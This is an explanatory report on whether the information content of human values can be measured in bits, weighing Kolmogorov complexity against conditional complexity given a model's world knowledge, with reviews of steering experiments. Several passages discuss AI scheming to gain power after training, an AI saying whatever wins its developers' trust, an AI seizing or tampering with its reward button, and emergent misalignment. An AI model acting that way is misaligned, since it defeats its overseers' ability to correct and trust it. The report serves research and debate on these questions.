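# Is the number of bits needed to specify human values a well-defined quantity?

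## Two meanings of "bits" and the claim under dispute

A specification of human values is a statement of what people value that is exact enough for a machine to act on. Writers on the subject usually picture it as a function that takes descriptions of two possible futures and returns the better one. This report calls that function the target, V. Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, often argue that V takes a great deal of information to write down. They state the amount in bits, the unit engineers use to measure files and messages. Whether any such amount exists is a question for algorithmic information theory, the mathematics of how short a description an object can have, and for the philosophy of value, which bears on whether there is a single V to describe.

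The number of bits needed to specify human values matters mainly because of an argument that compares it with the number of bits training provides. In this argument, specifying V takes N bits, and a learner gets M bits about V from its training signal, meaning the labels, comparisons, rewards or demonstrations from which it has to infer V. Because M is smaller than N, training leaves the goal undetermined, and something other than the evidence fixes what the system ends up pursuing.

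This works like the game of twenty questions, in which a well-chosen yes-or-no question halves the number of remaining candidates. If there are 2^30 candidate goals (about a billion) and the answers supply 20 bits, then 2^10 (about a thousand) remain, all consistent with what the learner has seen.

Several authors have made a version of the argument. The alignment researcher John Wentworth, in *the big picture of alignment talk part 1*, treats alignment as a search problem in which the main difficulty is collecting enough bits about what people value to rule out the unacceptable solutions. Arbital's *Complexity of value*, a reference page edited by Eliezer Yudkowsky and others, gives a numerical example in which an exact specification is 1,000 bytes long and the labelled data leave 50 of those bytes ambiguous. Fifty bytes are 400 bits, so up to 2^400 different goals would agree with the data.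 Barnett and Gillen, in *Misalignment and Catastrophe* (2024), argue without numbers that data do not determine a trained system's goal once it faces new kinds of problem, and that this difficulty grows with the complexity of the intended goal. Cao (2025), in *The Alignment Bottleneck*, gives the most formal version. He models human feedback as a channel of limited capacity and proves a lower bound on the learner's average error that depends on that capacity and on the logarithm of the number of candidate targets. If both are fixed, more labels do not reduce the bound.

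These versions have the same form but differ in what N and M stand for. On the Arbital page, N is the length of a program. For Cao, it is the logarithm of the number of candidates, which depends on the set of candidates the analyst chooses. Barnett and Gillen add in a note that by "complex" they mean how little the training algorithm's biases favour the goal, not necessarily program length. M also varies, and may be a set of labels or the capacity of the person giving them. The LessWrong post *value learning needs a low dimensional bottleneck* counts samples of behaviour, and argues that inferring a reward with many dimensions would take an unreasonable number of them.

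Even within one version, people disagree about the unit. In the discussion of the talk, Wentworth defined a bit as the ability to narrow a search space by a factor of two. A reader objected that the capacity of a channel is only an upper limit on what someone can learn through it. If you have a very fast connection to someone who speaks another language, more capacity won't help, because your problem is translation. Wentworth partly came to agree, and said that getting enough bits is less difficult than getting bits that are really about human values. The dispute is hard to follow or settle without two definitions.

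### Shannon information: bits in a message

The mathematician Claude Shannon founded information theory in 1948 with an engineering problem in view: how many bits does a sender need to transmit so that a receiver can reconstruct the message? The answer depends on how probable the possible messages are. An outcome of probability p carries log₂(1/p) bits, so rare outcomes carry more than common ones. The entropy of a source X is the average over its outcomes:

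H(X) = Σ p(x) · log₂(1/p(x))

Each side of a fair coin has probability 1/2 and carries 1 bit, so the entropy is 1 bit per toss. If a coin lands heads nine times in ten, heads carries 0.15 bit and tails 3.32 bits, so the entropy is 0.9 × 0.15 + 0.1 × 3.32, or about 0.47 bit per toss. A code that gives the most common sequences the shortest codewords can store a thousand tosses of this coin in about 470 bits on average.

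*Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (Bédard, 2025) illustrates the saving with a race between eight horses. A code that treats the horses alike needs 3 bits to name the winner. But if their chances of winning are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and, for each of the last four, 1/64, a code can use fewer bits on average by giving likelier winners shorter codewords. The lengths range from 1 bit for the favourite to 6 bits for each of the last four, and the average is 2 bits per race. No code that always lets the receiver recover the results has a lower average.

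All these figures depend on the probability distribution, and without one the Shannon information of a message is undefined. The same "heads" carries 1 bit for someone who thinks the coin is fair, 0.15 bits for someone who knows the bias, and 0 bits for someone who knows that both sides are heads.

To speak of information *about* something takes one more step. The mutual information between X and Y is the uncertainty in X minus the uncertainty that remains, on average, once Y is known:

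I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y)

Suppose V depends only on the answer to one yes-or-no question, the learner starts at even odds, and a human labeller answers correctly nine times in ten. The learner's uncertainty is 1 bit before the label and 0.47 bit after it, so the label supplies 0.53 bit about V. If the labeller then repeats the same answer from memory, the second label supplies no further information. The size of a training set on disk is therefore a poor guide to M, since a very large file may carry little information about the target.

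This is the natural reading of M, and it requires the learner to have a prior, which is the weight it gives each hypothesis about V before it sees the training signal. A learner that starts out almost certain of V can gain almost nothing from any amount of labelling, while one with a wide spread of hypotheses may gain a lot from the same labels.

### Kolmogorov complexity: bits in an object

Sometimes there is only one object and no credible distribution behind it. The mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov thought this was a real gap in Shannon's theory. *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity* (Grünwald and Vitányi, 2008) reproduces a passage in which he grants that the probabilistic definition works for a stream of congratulatory telegrams but doubts that it has any clear application to the information in a novel. Human values look more like the novel, because there is one human history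 and nobody knows of a random source that produces value systems with fixed frequencies.

The alternative is to measure the object by its shortest description, with computer programs as the descriptions. Ray Solomonoff, Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin arrived at this idea independently. Grünwald and Vitányi (2008), in *Algorithmic Information Theory*, date Solomonoff's work to 1960 and 1964, Kolmogorov's to 1965 and Chaitin's to 1966. According to Bédard, Solomonoff wanted a theory of induction, Kolmogorov a theory of information and Chaitin a theory of randomness. The measure is now called Kolmogorov complexity. For a string of digits x, K(x) is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints x and then halts. K(x) is a number only once someone has chosen the language the program is written in, called the reference language.

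The Python program `print("01"*500000)` produces a string of a million binary digits that alternates between 0 and 1. The program is 18 characters, or 144 bits, long, so K of the string is at most about 150 bits in Python. Doubling the string's length would add hardly anything.

The second string records a million tosses of a fair coin. A program can always quote it in full, which takes a million bits plus a small overhead. Almost no string of this length has a much shorter program. There are 2^1,000,000 such strings but fewer than 2^999,980 programs shorter than 999,980 bits, and each program prints at most one string. So fewer than one string in a million has a program more than 20 bits shorter than the string itself.

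By Shannon's measure, the alternating sequence and the jumbled one each carry exactly a million bits if the source is a fair coin, because each has probability 2^−1,000,000. Shannon's measure can also be smaller than Kolmogorov complexity. Grünwald and Vitányi point out that a source with only two possible messages has an entropy of at most 1 bit, although each message can have an arbitrarily large Kolmogorov complexity.

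You also can't tell a string's K from how it looks. The binary digits of π seem to have no pattern, but a short program can print as many of them as you want. A collection of seemingly unrelated items may likewise have a short description that nobody has found.

A conditional version, K(x|y), is the length of the shortest program that prints x when given y as input. Let x be the million coin tosses again. If y is an exact copy of x, a program of a few bytes suffices ("print the input"), and the same holds if y is x with every digit flipped. If y is x with ten digits wrong, the program must include their positions, which take about 20 bits each, so K(x|y) is around 200 bits plus a fixed overhead. If y is an unrelated run of tosses, it is almost certainly useless, and K(x|y) stays near a million. So K(x) can be very large while K(x|y) is tiny, and a claim about one implies little about the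 other unless y is specified.

The definition applies to functions as well as strings. K(V) is the length of the shortest program that takes descriptions of outcomes and ranks the outcomes as V does.

### The thesis and what it leaves open

The complexity-of-value thesis is the claim that human values have high Kolmogorov complexity, so no short explicit goal captures them. The Arbital page says that the things we want AIs to want are "complicated in the Kolmogorov-complexity sense", and contrasts them with a goal that could be stated in a few lines of code. It limits the claim to an AI that has to be complete as it stands, without looking at humans again. In a preface added later to the essay *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, Yudkowsky says the essay is about the algorithmic complexity of what an AI would have to *want*, and denies ever having argued that a superintelligent machine would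 find human values hard to understand or predict.

On this reading, N is K(V). *Kolomogorov complexity of human values*, another LessWrong post, roughly estimates it at between 10^8 and 10^12 bytes. The two ends of this range measure different things, so the ten-thousandfold spread is not quite a margin of error. The top figure is the size of a library of illustrated textbooks, with a hundred volumes on each of a hundred subjects relevant to keeping people alive and well. The bottom figure is a guess at what a competent parent has learned about raising children, and it assumes a system that already has a language model to predict how people would react. A reader commented that specifying human values to someone who has a snapshot of the Internet would take much less still, which is a claim about K(V|y), where y is the snapshot.

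So before anyone can compare N with M, four questions need answers.

N has to be stated relative to a reference language, because K(V) is a length in some language. A language with a built-in word for "what people would want on reflection" would give V a very short description. A theorem limits how much an object's description length can differ between two general-purpose languages, but the limit is a constant that depends on the pair. For a single object such as V, the size of that constant relative to N determines whether the limit is useful.

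No program computes K(x) for every x, so N could exist without any general method for finding it. In that case, it is unclear how much weight an estimate of N deserves, or how anyone would discover that the estimate was wrong.

K as defined requires an exact reproduction, but hardly anyone thinks a usable specification has to be exact. Arbital's statement of when the thesis is true requires only that the resulting AI achieve "enough of the possible value". *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) starts from the fact that developers already train systems on a partial encoding of human values, gathered from people's rankings of a model's answers, and looks for the conditions on the encoding's accuracy under which an agent with catastrophic values can still slip through. N could refer to any of a range of lengths until someone states a tolerance, which is how far a specification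 may depart from V and still count as a match.

The argument depends on M being smaller than N, which is a valid comparison only if both measure the same kind of quantity. Both are expressed in bits, but the word may mean different things in the two cases. As proponents state the thesis, N is the length of a program for one particular object. M is most naturally read as an average reduction in uncertainty, relative to a prior over many possible objects.

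## The view that human values have a large description length

The usual argument that human values have a large description length comes from Yudkowsky's page on Arbital. It starts from the orthogonality thesis, the claim that a machine of any intelligence can have almost any goal, including a pointless one such as making as many paperclips as possible. Complexity of value is the further claim that the code for a machine that pursued human values would have to be long. The orthogonality thesis doesn't imply this. It could be true even if such a machine needed scarcely more code than one that made diamonds, in which case a careful programmer could write the code.

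### Frankena's list

Yudkowsky begins with the philosopher William Frankena's 1973 list of things that are good for their own sake. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value*, it is one of the most comprehensive lists of its kind. It includes life, health, pleasure, knowledge, beauty, virtue, friendship, fairness, achievement, freedom, security, novelty and a good name.

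Some of these values look like means to others. Free people tend to be happier, so perhaps freedom matters only because it makes people happy. Yudkowsky tests this idea by asking what a very powerful machine would do if it were built only to maximize happiness. A weak machine that could only nudge society might well nudge it towards freedom, but a powerful one would create a huge number of brains set to maximum happiness, with no freedom. If you think something is lost in that outcome, you value freedom for itself. Yudkowsky thinks most attempts to reduce one value to another fail in this way.

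The test gives a reason to think the items are distinct, but not that they take many bits to state. Frankena's wording takes about 600 characters, or roughly 4,900 bits. It is short because the reader already knows what friendship and fairness are. A program needs explicit definitions, and Yudkowsky doubts that many of these terms have a simple definition that separates the valuable forms from the worthless ones. He concludes that the list would not fit into a page of Python.

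Evolution is another reason to expect many separate values. An older LessWrong wiki entry on the thesis, which refers readers to Arbital, says natural selection turned selection pressures into psychological drives. Each drive now operates without reference to reproduction, so there is no reason to expect the drives to reduce to one thing or to each other. The entry also concedes that some of these values may be morally irrelevant, and that the relevant ones could form a small, manageable subset.

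### The contrast with truth-finding

Yudkowsky thinks some of what the mind does is simple at bottom. Finding out facts may come down to preferring hypotheses that are simpler and that match the evidence. Natural selection shaped human reasoning on questions such as where to find fruit, which snakes are poisonous and who is plotting against whom. People later used the same reasoning to work out the motions of the planets and general relativity, which had no bearing on their ancestors' survival. If correct answers share a simple core, a learner that gets enough varied questions right has probably learned that core, and will do well on unfamiliar kinds of questions.

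On this view, values have no such core. They have many independent parts, and you can infer little about the rest from knowing some of them. A system that behaves well on some problems may therefore behave badly on a very different one. Yudkowsky concludes that if an AI seems to produce correct moral answers from nowhere, its developers should suspect that it has learned to say whatever makes them trust it.

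The comparison is somewhat uneven. The two rules are a method for acquiring knowledge, and they are short because they leave out the knowledge itself. Everything people know about snakes, planets and rockets fills a great many books, and Frankena's list is comparable to those books rather than to the rules. A method for learning what people value would be a closer match for the rules, and it might also be short. Yudkowsky replies that nobody currently knows a simple rule that takes in observations of people and returns their true values, but one could still be found.

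A defender could add that feedback from the world corrects factual mistakes but not mistaken goals. A rocket that goes off course exposes an error in the calculation, but a machine with the wrong goal may never observe anything that counts against that goal. This is a good reason to expect values to generalise worse than factual reasoning, but it applies equally to goals with short descriptions and goals with long ones.

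### From many values to a long program

Having many values doesn't guarantee that the shortest program specifying them is long, because a simple rule can generate a lot of variety. Yudkowsky addresses this with three propositions that together would imply the thesis: intrinsic complexity, incompressibility and fragility. The first two directly concern the program's length. Fragility, the claim that a specification with a small part missing loses most of the value, concerns how exact the program must be.

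Intrinsic complexity is the claim that value consists of many independent facts that no single simple rule generates. Yudkowsky imagines a programmer trying to explain worthwhile happiness to an AI. The AI first suggests filling the universe with tiny learning algorithms that receive high rewards. After some explanation and several sets of labelled examples, it suggests a human brain with a wire in its pleasure centre, and later a person living in a simulation. The programmer objects that the relationships there would not be real, and the AI asks what a good relationship is. The AI could not have worked out any of the programmer's answers from the previous ones, so each answer adds information.

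*The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* gives a similar example that doesn't involve AI. An imaginary device, the Outcome Pump, keeps resetting time until a specified outcome occurs. Your mother is trapped in a burning building, so you wish for her to be as far as possible from the building's centre. The gas main explodes and throws her body into the sky. You rule out explosions, and she falls from a second-storey window and breaks her neck. To make the wish safe, you would have to account for her health, her state of mind, her friends, the family dog and how you would trade these off against each other, until the wish became a table of your verdicts on every possible course of events. Yudkowsky grants that some finite description covers all the judgements you would make, since your brain is finite, but he sees no reason to think it is small.

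Both stories are mainly about how hard it is to write a goal by hand, which is not the same as K(V). Yudkowsky says that specifying worthwhile happiness would be at least as hard as hand-coding a rule that recognises pictures of cats, which he considers impossible. Yet training algorithms have found programs that recognise cats. Even a short program can be hard to find. Someone who saw only the digits of π might ask for them one at a time forever, although a short program generates them all. We would expect the AI's endless questions if value had no short description, but also if it had one that neither party had noticed.

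### Counting short programs

Incompressibility is the claim that human values have no short description. Philosophers and scientists have proposed several candidates. Jeremy Bentham tried to reduce all value to pleasure, and the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber tried to reduce it to better compression of what one perceives. Yudkowsky thinks both attempts failed, but admits that no single demonstration rules out every future attempt. He relies instead on a counting argument that few strings have short descriptions.

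The count works as it did for the million coin tosses. There are 2^8000 strings of 1,000 bytes and fewer than 2^7921 programs of 990 bytes or less, so the fraction of strings that compress this far is below

2^7921 / 2^8000 = 2^−79,

or about one in 6 × 10^23. The figure on the Arbital page is fewer than 1 in 1,024, which is roughly right for a saving of ten bits but not of ten bytes. The published bound is true but far too weak, and correcting it helps Yudkowsky's case. For a really simple principle of 10 bytes, the fraction is below 2^−7919.

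*How Many Strings Are Easy to Predict?* (Kalnishkan, Vovk and Vyugin, 2005) gives the general rule. Among strings of n bits, the fraction whose complexity is below n − m is on the order of 2^−m. This holds in every reference language, although different languages give short programs to different strings. Reading such a fraction as a probability requires treating all strings of the same length as equally likely, as Kalnishkan, Vovk and Vyugin point out for their own version of the result.

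Evolution, culture and upbringing produced human values, which were not drawn at random from a set of strings, and orderly processes often leave order in what they produce. For example, a common compression program will shorten a 1,000-byte passage of ordinary English prose by well over 100 bytes, although any given program can shorten fewer than one in 2^799 strings of that length by that much. Merely being written in Python would put a specification of V in a tiny minority, since most strings of characters are not valid Python. Kalnishkan and colleagues remark that predictable sequences are a tiny fraction of the total but happen to be the ones people are especially interested in.

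The count doesn't establish whether V has a short program. It does show that no method can give most candidates short programs, so anyone who thinks V has one needs a reason to believe it is an exception.

### Simplicity as the claim that needs evidence

Some defenders of the thesis turn that demand for a reason into a separate argument, which they call an antiprediction. On LessWrong, the word means a confident statement that sounds startling but is close to what you would believe from ignorance alone. For example, if you have no idea whether a process takes nanoseconds or centuries, you can still say that it is very unlikely to take between one and three years. If you spread your belief evenly over every order of magnitude from a nanosecond to a thousand years, that interval gets about 2.4% of it. Similarly, a lottery ticket must either win or lose, but the odds aren't even, because the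 ticket is one combination among millions.

An agent could have any of an enormous number of value systems, and only a few of them are simple. For people to have one of the simple ones, some process would have had to build them cleanly, with that value system explicitly controlling their behavior. Human brains don't look like that. They hold a lot of information, much of it accidental detail, and it would be odd if all of it had a simple summary, much as it would be odd if the air in a room gathered in one corner. Complexity is therefore the default assumption, and anyone who thinks values are simple has the burden of proof.

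This argument is stronger than the bare count because it relies on a fact about brains. But it assumes that the accidental detail is part of what people value, and some of it clearly isn't. A person with Tourette's syndrome, for example, may curse at random without valuing cursing. Critics suspect that people would discard much more of the detail with enough reflection. Simplicity is also rare among random strings but common in mathematics, so a defender has to argue that values are more like random strings than mathematical objects.

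Occam's razor, which a critic might also appeal to, gives more weight to simple hypotheses, but someone who accepts it can still expect V to be long. In the usual formal version, each extra bit of length halves the weight of a single hypothesis but roughly doubles the number of hypotheses, so the total weight at each length falls only slowly.

### How large a number

In a 2024 comment, Yudkowsky suggested "a few tens of thousands of bits" and used 13,333 as a placeholder. He considered the exact figure largely unimportant as long as it lies between a hundred and a billion. A goal picked at random would match even a 100-bit specification with probability only 2^−100. He was counting the information that has to get into a system's preferences, as opposed to its knowledge, and he did not claim that getting it there is hard. It might be as easy as having people enter 13,333 yes-or-no answers,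 so his estimate doesn't by itself imply that training supplies too few bits.

The stand-in is hard to reconcile with the claim about Python. At 8 bits a character, 13,333 bits is about 1,670 characters, which is less than a page of code. Neither figure is a measurement, so the conflict may not be significant. The two would be consistent if the system that received the 13,333 answers already had concepts such as friendship, but then the figure would be a conditional complexity, K(V|y), where y is what the system knows.

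*A case for specialisation in non-human entities* (El-Mhamdi, Hoang and Tighanimine, 2025) reports a conjecture that many everyday tasks, such as recommending content, drafting emails and translating, have no formal specification shorter than a million lines of code. A specification here is a program that decides whether any other program does the task properly. At 40 characters a line, a million lines is 320 million bits, about 24,000 times Yudkowsky's stand-in but still within his range.

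They support the conjecture with examples but give no proof. The European Union's AI Act is 144 pages long and still far from a formal specification, and the standards for web languages such as HTML are also very long. These documents are weak evidence for the conjecture, which is that no short description exists. People who write standards have some motive to be brief, but a long document doesn't rule out a much shorter one.

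### The truth condition and its exemptions

Yudkowsky also states when the thesis would count as true. Developers who keep to "viable and acceptable" methods must have no "reliably knowable way" of writing a goal that is object-level, has low algorithmic complexity and still leads the AI to achieve enough value, on any reasonable definition of value. The qualifiers matter:

- The method has to be viable and acceptable. A tiny program that found human values by re-running evolution would not refute the thesis, because it would need unrealistic computing power and would create and discard whole intelligent species.
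- The short specification has to be reliably knowable. One that exists but that nobody could recognise doesn't count.
- "Low" complexity has no stated threshold, although Yudkowsky elsewhere speaks of a page of Python or five lines.
- The AI has to achieve "enough" value. He mentions 90% of the potential value, and even 20%.
- What counts as a reasonable definition of value remains open.
- The preferences have to be object-level, meaning that they name what the AI should bring about and not how it should find out.

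With these qualifiers, the thesis is no longer equivalent to the claim that K(V) is large. The thesis could be true even if K(V) were only 500 bits, because people might be unable to tell which 500-bit program was the right one. It could also be false even if K(V) were enormous, because some short goal might achieve 20% of the possible value, and that might be enough.

The restriction to object-level preferences leaves out the solutions Yudkowsky calls "meta". In a comment below the Arbital page, its author gives three examples. The first is coherent extrapolated volition, a proposal that an AI should work out what people would want if they knew more and had thought for longer. The second is an AI that notices ambiguities in its labelled data and asks people about them, and the third is an AI that models people's minds to work out what they mean. Programs like these could be short even if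 V is long, because they would extract most of the information from people instead of containing it. In the notation of conditional complexity, K(V) could be large while K(V|people) is small.

El-Mhamdi and colleagues recommend something similar for tasks that are hard to specify. No society has managed to write down the correct punishment for every convicted criminal. Democracies have instead written constitutions, which specify how to change the law, and the researchers want comparable rules of governance for algorithms whose goals are partly open-ended.

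Another commenter on the Arbital page asks whether the size of N then makes any practical difference, since nobody is ready to commit irrevocably to a written goal. The commenter thinks this would be true even if everyone were certain they wanted only diamonds. One reply is that the size matters for limited tasks. If simple rules could separate good outcomes from catastrophic ones in everyday jobs, people could build an AI that did only those jobs and leave the long-term questions open. But if an AI needs a long specification just to paint all the cars pink without also filling the galaxies with pink cars, limiting it to small jobs does not avoid the problem.

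## The view that the length is small for a reader who already knows the world

Someone can accept that V has no short self-contained description and still expect developers to need only a few bits to specify it. A modern AI system already has a world model, W, by the time anyone gives it a goal. W is the knowledge of the world that the system acquired earlier in training, and much of it is about people. The length that matters is then the conditional complexity K(V|W).

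The chain rule of algorithmic information theory connects this length to K(V):

K(V) ≤ K(W) + K(V|W) + a small logarithmic term

The bound holds because the shortest program that prints W, followed by the shortest program that turns W into V, produces V with no input. The shortest program for V therefore can't be much longer than the two combined. The last term covers a record of where one program ends and the other begins. If W is a language model that fills 8 gigabytes, or 6.4 × 10^10 bits, that record takes about 70 bits. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, prove a nearly identical bound in which V is a task and W is a language model.

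Suppose K(V) is a billion bits. The chain rule then requires K(W) and K(V|W) to add up to roughly a billion or more. A large W can meet that requirement alone, so K(V|W) could be only a hundred bits, but it doesn't have to be that small. An 8-gigabyte catalogue of star positions would also satisfy the inequality, but it wouldn't help specify what people value.

### What a pointer costs

Alignment researchers use the term "pointer" for a short description that picks out a concept already present in W. A pointer is like a library's shelf mark, which is much shorter than the book it identifies and useless without the library.

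The philosopher Joe Carlsmith made rough estimates of the sizes of a concept and a pointer in *Scheming AIs* (2023), a report on whether AI systems might behave well in training only to gain power later. He was examining the argument that training favours such schemers because it favours simple goals. Many different goals could motivate scheming, so a schemer could have a very simple one, whereas a goal such as "be helpful and honest" seems complicated. Carlsmith wanted to know how many fewer parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up a neural network, a model would need for the simpler goal. He used parameters rather than program length partly because program length depends on the programming language.

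Carlsmith started with a model of about a trillion parameters. He assumed that at most 1% of them, or 10 billion, represent concepts as complex as honesty, and that the model has at least 10,000 such concepts. Dividing 10 billion by 10,000 gives a million parameters per concept. He considers this estimate conservative because a large dictionary has about 500,000 words, and with that many concepts the figure would be 20,000. Even at a million, a schemer whose goal took one parameter would need only 999,999 fewer parameters than a model whose goal was as complex as honesty, which is about a millionth of the model.

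The division gives an average, and it assumes each parameter serves a single concept. Networks share parameters among concepts, so honesty might depend on far more than a million of them. You also couldn't cut out a million parameters and have a definition of honesty that worked on its own.

Carlsmith thinks the absolute size of a goal's description matters less than which concepts a model already has. A schemer would also need the concept of honesty, if only to appear honest, so leaving honesty out of its goal wouldn't save the parameters that represent it. The only extra parameters are those needed to make a concept into a goal. He compares pleasure with wabi-sabi, a Japanese ideal of imperfect and impermanent beauty. Wabi-sabi may take more parameters to represent, but once a model has both concepts, it isn't obvious that pursuing wabi-sabi takes more parameters than pursuing pleasure.

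To estimate the extra length, he supposes that the model has 2^50 concepts, or about 10^15, that could serve as goals. There are 2^50 strings of 50 bits, so each concept can have its own string, and an efficient code needs no more than 50 bits on average. At one parameter per bit, a pointer to a typical concept takes about 50 parameters, or one twenty-billionth of the model.

Carlsmith doubts that anyone should rely much on this picture. "Pointer" suggests that the model holds its goal in a separate slot, and real networks may have nothing like that. He is still more doubtful about the "database", in which pleasure might be the 15th entry and wabi-sabi the 125,355th. Someone who thinks simple concepts are also easier to point to would have to explain why storage and retrieval work that way. There is a further problem with his own numbers, because a trillion-parameter model can't store 10^15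 concepts as separate entries when it has a thousand times fewer parameters than concepts. Most of the concepts would have to be combinations that the model could construct when needed, and 50 bits would be the length of the instructions for constructing one, written in an unknown code.

### Barnett's function

Matthew Barnett (not the Barnett of Barnett and Gillen) made a related argument in a 2024 exchange with Yudkowsky. He imagined a transparent function that gives a number for how good a state of the world is, and whose ratings people can rely on in practice. Once such a function exists, he argued, an AI need only care about maximizing it, and referring to the function is simple however long its code is. Barnett thinks large language models have brought such a function closer. He distinguishes this from the claim that the models understand human values, because an AI could understand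 those values without giving people a usable rating of outcomes.

If f is the function, K(V|f) is a few dozen bits, because the program only has to return whatever f returns. Having f does not change K(V), and Yudkowsky replied that even a perfect black box would not change the complexity of what has to get inside the AI. He also objected that nobody can connect a function directly to an AI's motives, because the function has to exist physically. If it is a person pressing a button, an AI that experiments will find that drugging the person, or building a robot to seize the button, produces the same signal. "This function" could then refer to the person's judgement, the button or the signal. All three have short pointers, so shortness alone doesn't favour the one Barnett means.

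Beren Millidge, who posts on LessWrong as beren, thinks a separate function may be unnecessary. In his view, a language model already represents human values well after pretraining, when it learns to predict a huge body of text, so later training "merely" has to give those values primacy rather than specify them from scratch. He makes an exception for a truly arbitrary morality that human writing doesn't contain. If he is right, small adjustments should achieve a lot when people have written about the desired conduct, and less when nobody has written the rule down.

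### Goodness and elephants

The main question in a LessWrong discussion was which of the two lengths the evidence concerns. The post, *value learning needs a low dimensional bottleneck*, argues that human values are learnable only because evolution restricted motivation to a few narrow channels. One commenter offered further evidence from research on emergent misalignment. Researchers had fine-tuned a language model (trained it further) to write flawed code, and it also began to praise Nazis and give other harmful answers on unrelated subjects.

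One or a few directions inside the model often control this change. As a model processes text, it produces long lists of numbers called activations. A direction is a fixed pattern across such a list, and adding more of it shifts the model's output towards some quality. The commenter inferred that an extremely small part of the model underlies its understanding of morality.

Another commenter replied that models probably also have only one direction, or very few, for "elephant". That doesn't mean you could explain elephants to an alien who had never heard of them by sending one 16-bit number. The numbers that make up a direction work because the rest of the model already contains an understanding of goodness, which the numbers themselves don't describe.

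The commenter who had raised the directions largely agreed, and offered a different bound. A model's conception of goodness is presumably in the weights that the direction acts on. Some capable models have only 8 billion parameters, or 8 gigabytes at one byte each, and they also hold a lot of unrelated information. So a decent approximation of goodness must fit into 8 gigabytes.

By the chain rule, the direction is evidence about K(V|W), while 8 gigabytes is an upper bound on K(V), or at least on the complexity of whatever approximation the model contains. That figure falls within the earlier LessWrong estimate of 10^8 to 10^12 bytes. The bound is very loose, because nobody knows what fraction of the weights has to do with goodness. The commenter wanted a way to measure that fraction.

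The commenter who wrote the elephant reply also questioned whether evolution's narrow channels would make values simple. A short reward function in the brain stem doesn't limit the length of what a person comes to value, because the person also learns from a lifetime of experience, and all the detail of that experience can end up in their values. The commenter still thought human values were small enough to leave plenty of spare capacity in a human brain.

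### Changing a model with very few numbers

Several experiments measure how little information it takes to change what a model does. The most literal pointer is a new word. *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering* (2025) describes adding an invented word to the vocabulary of Mistral 7B Instruct and training only the 4,096 numbers that represent it. A user could then use one invented word to ask for answers of fewer than 50 words, and another to ask for answers aimed at schoolchildren. The smallest version of the comparison method, LoRA, which adds small trainable matrices to a model, would have trained 425,984 parameters. At 16 bits per number, each new word takes 65,536 bits, which have no meaning outside that model.

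In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a model with 7.6 billion parameters, on GSM8K, a set of school-level maths word problems. They left the original weights unchanged and trained only 13 numbers, which control the strength of fixed random adjustments. Accuracy rose from 76% to 91% when training rewarded correct answers, but only to 83% when the model imitated worked solutions.

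Thirteen 16-bit numbers take up 208 bits. The description must also include the code that constructs the adjustments, which is probably longer than 208 bits. The gain on GSM8K may be overstated, because the paper also reports a score of 88.2% that other researchers measured for the untrained model. But in a separate run on harder problems, training 13 parameters raised the average score on six maths tests from 40.3% to 50.1%, while training every parameter raised it to 55.2%.

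Vergara-Browne and colleagues count the code as well, so their figures come closest to measuring conditional complexity. They define the complexity of a task at a given score as the length of the shortest program that achieves that score. The conditional version lets the program use a particular model's weights. Since they can't compute the shortest length, they build programs and treat the length of each one that reaches the score as an upper bound. They count the Python script and any compressed data or parameters toward the length, but not the software libraries.

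A 4,358-bit program using the weights of the pretrained model Olmo3-32B scored 72.2% on GSM8K. The pretrained models in the study scored between 2.6% and 29.6% without help. Reaching 78.4% with Olmo3-32B took about 1.2 million bits. On English-to-French translation, a 3,992-bit program raised the smaller Olmo3-7B's BLEU score, which measures overlap with reference translations, from 22.63 to 34.43.

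Conditional complexity also changed greatly with W. A pretrained version of another model, SmolLM3, needed 5 × 10^10 bits to reach its highest score on GSM8K. After post-training, which teaches a model to follow instructions and solve problems, lengthening the program beyond about 10^4 bits made little difference to the score. The post-training data included GSM8K's training problems, which may partly explain the drop. In that case, much of the information was still necessary, but post-training had moved it into W.

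Maths and translation are skills, so these results don't directly concern values. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, studied something closer to character. They recorded the activations of three large models answering 240 questions in each of 275 roles, such as consultant or ghost, and also recorded the models answering as the default assistant. They then subtracted the average activations for the roles from the average for the default assistant, which gave a single direction. Steering a model towards the assistant end of this direction reinforced helpful and harmless behaviour, and steering it away made the model more likely to take on other identities.

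Between 4 and 19 directions accounted for 70% of the variation among roles. For one model, Lu and colleagues compared the versions from before and after post-training and found nearly the same main directions in both. This supports beren's claim that pretraining supplies the concepts. But the role directions accounted for only 19% to 34% of the variation in activations during ordinary conversations. These directions describe how characters differ and leave out most of what a character needs in order to say anything.

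For some traits, the pointer can be an ordinary sentence. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains how researchers extract a "persona vector" from only a description of a trait. They take the difference between the average activations for responses that show the trait and for responses that don't. A description of 100 characters is 800 bits. With W and a standard procedure, that is enough to produce a vector of thousands of numbers.

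Something like Carlsmith's database exists. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* uses a tool that breaks a model's activations into about 2 million features. The researchers look for features that became less active after fine-tuning on bad advice, then turn individual ones up or down to see whether they affect misalignment. Picking one feature from the full list takes 21 bits, but you would still need the list, which is very large and which researchers had to derive from the model.

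Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) partly test beren's exception in *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models*. They fine-tuned 18 language models with LoRA and separated the effect on the activations into a part that was the same for every input and a part that varied. The constant part alone kept 88% of the improvement on traits such as answering in a given persona, and 92% on simple operations such as copying the input. It kept 74% on a letter cipher and a lookup table with arbitrary entries, which pretraining could not have taught. The share was lowest for these arbitrary rules, as the view predicts, though the difference is modest.

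Another result from the same experiments makes learning with few parameters weaker evidence of prior knowledge. When Gröger and colleagues trained a constant adjustment directly, it learned the arbitrary rules as well as LoRA did. On one small model, such an adjustment contains about 40,000 numbers, or 640,000 bits, which is plenty of room to store a table, so its success doesn't show that W already contained the answer. The experiment by Morris and colleagues provides better evidence, because its 208 bits can hold very little new knowledge about mathematics.

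### The right concept or a nearby one

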